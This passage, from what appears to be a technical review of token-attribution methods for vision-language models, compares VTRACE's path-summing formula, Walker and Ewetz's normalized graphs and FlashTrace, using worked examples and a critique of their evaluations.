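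The difference was small but held for phrases of every length. However, the researchers didn't control for position. The prompt asked for content before style, so style and mood phrases probably came later, when there were more earlier words to subtract. The study also used only corrected maps, so it doesn't show what the subtraction changed.

The maps outlined objects only roughly. Their overlap with masks from SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names, was 23% for objects and 19% for named figures such as the Virgin Mary. The model that wrote the descriptions named the right artist in about 82% of its attempts but the right title in only 28%. How concentrated a map was did not help to tell correct names from wrong ones.

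### Adding up the paths to a later word

Yuan and colleagues take the opposite approach with a method called VTRACE. It first measures how much each token contributes directly to each later token. At every layer, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to the vector of a later token $j$. Each earlier token $i$ supplies part of this update through each attention head $h$, equal to an attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$ times a transformed value vector $f_i$. The direct weight is

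$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\, \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)} \cdot \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big)}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rVert},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. For visual tokens, $\tilde f_i$ is $f_i$ minus the average over all visual tokens, so a patch gets no credit for what every patch contributes. VTRACE treats the prompt's tokens in the same way. The dot product measures how far the contribution points in the direction of the whole update.

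VTRACE then divides the matrix by its largest entry and adds the contributions that pass through other tokens. Take the second "horse" in the description of the horse and the fence, and suppose that a patch on the horse has these weights after the division:

| Path from the horse patch to the second "horse" | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Through the first "horse" | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
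| Through "grey" | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.55 |

A background patch has a direct weight of 0.10 and no other path. It ranks above the horse patch if only direct weights count, but far below it once the software adds the paths through earlier words.

Matrix multiplication does this for all tokens together. An entry of $W^2$ is the sum over all two-step paths between two tokens, an entry of $W^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. With $W$ now standing for the rescaled matrix and $T$ for the number of tokens, the total is

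$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} W^{T-1} = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much long paths count, and the example uses $\gamma = 1$, as VTRACE does by default. The formula is exact because contributions only run forwards. No path can have more than $T-1$ steps, so $W^T$ is zero. Multiplying $I + \gamma W + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}W^{T-1}$ by $I - \gamma W$ then cancels everything except $I$.

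The balance between direct and indirect evidence depends heavily on the scale of the weights. If every weight in the example is divided by 10, the horse patch gets 0.005 directly and 0.005 through the two words, for a total of 0.010, which only ties with the background patch. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 instead also produces a tie. Because VTRACE divides by the largest entry in the matrix, one unusually strong link anywhere in the text can change the balance for every word.

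The sum over all paths also grows with the number of written tokens between a patch and the target. With 100 such tokens and every direct weight equal to 0.05, the sum is $0.05 \times 1.05^{100}$, or about 6.6, roughly 130 times the direct weight. If every weight is 0.01, the sum is only 2.7 times the direct weight. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, $\gamma = 1$ worked best for VTRACE, but about 0.5 worked best when they applied the same sum to direct weights from another method. The best value of $\gamma$ therefore depends on how the direct weights are calculated.

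VTRACE scores each token by multiplying the credit that flows from it to the target by one plus the credit that flows into it from earlier tokens. Visual tokens also attend to earlier visual tokens, so patches near the bottom of the image have more possible sources of incoming credit. This may raise their scores for reasons unrelated to the target.

### Putting image and prompt on one scale

Visual tokens tend to get lower scores than words in the prompt, which makes a joint ranking hard to interpret. VTRACE corrects for this by measuring how much each source matters to the response. It replaces the image, the prompt text or both with padding and records the loss in the response's log-probability. With $C_I$, $C_T$ and $C_{IT}$ for these losses, the image's contribution is

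$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(C_I + C_{IT} - C_T),$$

and the formula for the text swaps $C_I$ and $C_T$. This is the image's Shapley value, the average of what it adds with and without the text.

For example, losses of 6 nats without the image, 2 without the text and 10 without both give the image a contribution of 7 and the text 3. If the visual tokens' scores add up to 2 and the prompt's to 8, VTRACE multiplies every visual score by 9.33 so that the image has 70% of the total. This step doesn't change the order of the patches, so it can't improve a map of the image alone.

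The losses come from the whole response, so a map for a late word uses the same split between image and prompt as a map for an early word, even if the late word depends much less on either.

### What the sum over paths changes

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the evidence included an officer's cap, and the model's reasoning contained words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct weights ranked a patch on the cap 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st. Adding all paths raised it to 2nd, because many weak paths together mattered more than the strongest one.

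Summing over paths also changed where the credit for answers went. The image's share rose from 0.7% with direct weights to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. With direct weights, 58% of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens just before it, whereas with all paths 75% went to tokens further back.

The main tests used six sets of visual reasoning questions. The researchers blurred image patches or restored them in the order of the map, and scored the model's original response each time. Results for Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the longer paths were:

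| Test | All paths | Direct weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Image, insertion (higher is better) | 0.631 | 0.578 |
| Image, deletion (lower is better) | 0.327 | 0.362 |
| Image and prompt, insertion | 0.610 | 0.470 |
| Image and prompt, deletion | 0.187 | 0.273 |

Without the longer paths, VTRACE does about as well on the image as the stronger competing methods, so most of its advantage comes from adding those paths. Rescaling the image scores helped less, raising joint insertion from 0.602 to 0.610.

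VTRACE did better than all seven competing methods on these scores with Qwen3-VL-8B, but not always with other models. On one set of visual puzzles, a simpler method that multiplies attention matrices across layers had a slightly higher image insertion score for InternVL3.5-8B, at 0.622 against 0.617.

### Other ways of tracing through text

Walker and Ewetz use the same sum over paths in their attribution graphs for text models. Their formula, $A(I-A)^{-1}$, equals $(I-A)^{-1} - I$, where $A$ here is their matrix of direct weights. But they rescale the weights so that each generated token's incoming credit adds up to one.

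In the horse example, the weights into the second "horse" are 0.05, 0.10, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing each by their total, 1.15, gives the background patch 0.09. The horse patch gets 0.04 directly and 0.87 through the two words, which depend only on it. The credit always adds up to one, whereas VTRACE's sum can grow with the length of the text. But a word that barely depends on its inputs still passes on a full unit of credit, much as rescaling can make a faint map look vivid.

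Their experiments used sentences instead of single tokens. In maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. Tracing through the model's reasoning raised this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.46.

Another of Walker and Ewetz's examples is closer to image description. A model had to list some of the facts in its prompt, and the graph for its later choices attributed them partly to the fact it had listed first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. In an image description, a traced map for "bucket" might likewise highlight the horse because the model had finished describing it. The horse would then help explain why the model mentioned a bucket, but it would not be evidence that the image contains one.

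FlashTrace (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also began as a method for text models. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reported that a model's own reasoning received about 80% of the credit for its answer, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. FlashTrace first attributes the answer to everything before it. It then attributes the reasoning tokens themselves, weighting them by the credit they received.

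Suppose 10% of the credit for an answer goes to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and 40% of the credit for the reasoning goes to the input. Tracing the reasoning's share back one step raises the input's total to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. The remaining 54% stays with the reasoning. Pan and colleagues used one such step in all their experiments, so evidence that passes through a long chain of words may not be traced all the way back to the input.

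Tracing back only one step, as FlashTrace does, was nearly as accurate as a full token-by-token trace. On questions that need several facts, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.116 for the full trace and 0.128 for FlashTrace. The full trace took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. The benefit of tracing was clearest when the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments. There, FlashTrace placed 51–76% of the relevant input tokens in its top tenth, compared with 14–25% for a related method without the extra step.

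All three methods drop negative contributions. If the first "horse" makes a second "horse" less likely because the model avoids repetition, their scores leave out that influence. Walker and Ewetz explain that multiplying signed weights along paths makes the totals unstable. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a later method for reasoning models, produces signed scores.

### Do the paths carry visual evidence?

Multiplying weights along a path assumes that a word passes on all the information it received from the image in the same proportion. That can credit the wrong object. Suppose a horse patch contributes 0.8 to "horse", "horse" contributes 0.5 to "eating", and "eating" contributes 0.5 to "bucket". The product is 0.20. If a patch on the bucket has a direct weight of 0.15 and no other path, the horse patch ranks higher for "bucket". Yet recolouring the horse would probably leave "bucket" just as likely,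 because the colour information from the horse patch is irrelevant to that word.

Pan and colleagues say their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not its causal effect. Walker and Ewetz likewise describe their graph as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's computation.

VTRACE also doesn't account for the order of layers. It averages the weights over layers before multiplying them, so a path can combine what the first "horse" received at layer 30 with what the second "horse" received from it at layer 5, before the first "horse" contained that information. Information from late layers can still move forward through the model's choice of words, because each chosen word becomes a new input, but the product of two averages doesn't distinguish that route from an impossible one.

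Yuan and colleagues' evaluation can't settle this because it keeps the written text fixed. When they blur a patch, the model recomputes the hidden states of all the written words, so the test captures visual information that those states pass on, as does an ordinary masking test under teacher forcing. But if the first "horse" would have been "cow" without the patch, the test misses the effect of that change on later words. Tracing is also meant to credit image evidence that influences later words by changing earlier ones, and this evaluation doesn't test that.

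The main evaluation also scores the whole response. In the invented figures for the horse description, removing the image lowered the log-probability of the first "horse" by 2.9 nats and the second by 0.2. Blurring the horse would therefore make the response less probable mostly through the first mention. A map that ranks the horse highly would score well whether or not the second mention got its information from the first. The results support VTRACE as a way to map a complete response, but they are much weaker evidence for its maps of a single late word.

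Most of the evidence also comes from reasoning tasks, where earlier sentences are supposed to lead to the answer, whereas a description often moves on to something new. Yuan and colleagues note that VTRACE can miss regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. It could therefore miss the region showing a bucket when the model is about to mention the bucket for the first time.

Subtraction and tracing are therefore likely to fail on different words:

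| Later word | Likely problem with subtraction | Likely problem with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| "fork", after "plate" | Little, if the two maps differ enough | Adds the plate through the word "plate" |
| "animal", after "grey horse" | Removes the horse | Little, if the earlier words really supplied the evidence |
| "rider", after "horse" | Removes the horse that distinguishes a rider from a man | May give the horse more credit than the person |
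| "bucket", after "horse" and "eating" | Little, unless the maps overlap | May rank the horse above the bucket |

These studies do not directly compare the two approaches. Yuan and colleagues did not test TAM, and Liang and colleagues did not test VTRACE or FlashTrace. Comparing the published methods would also not isolate the effect of how they handle earlier words, because TAM starts from what the visual tokens resemble and VTRACE from what attention passes between tokens. A fairer test would start both from the same direct scores, such as the losses from masking, and vary only how they handle the influence of earlier words.
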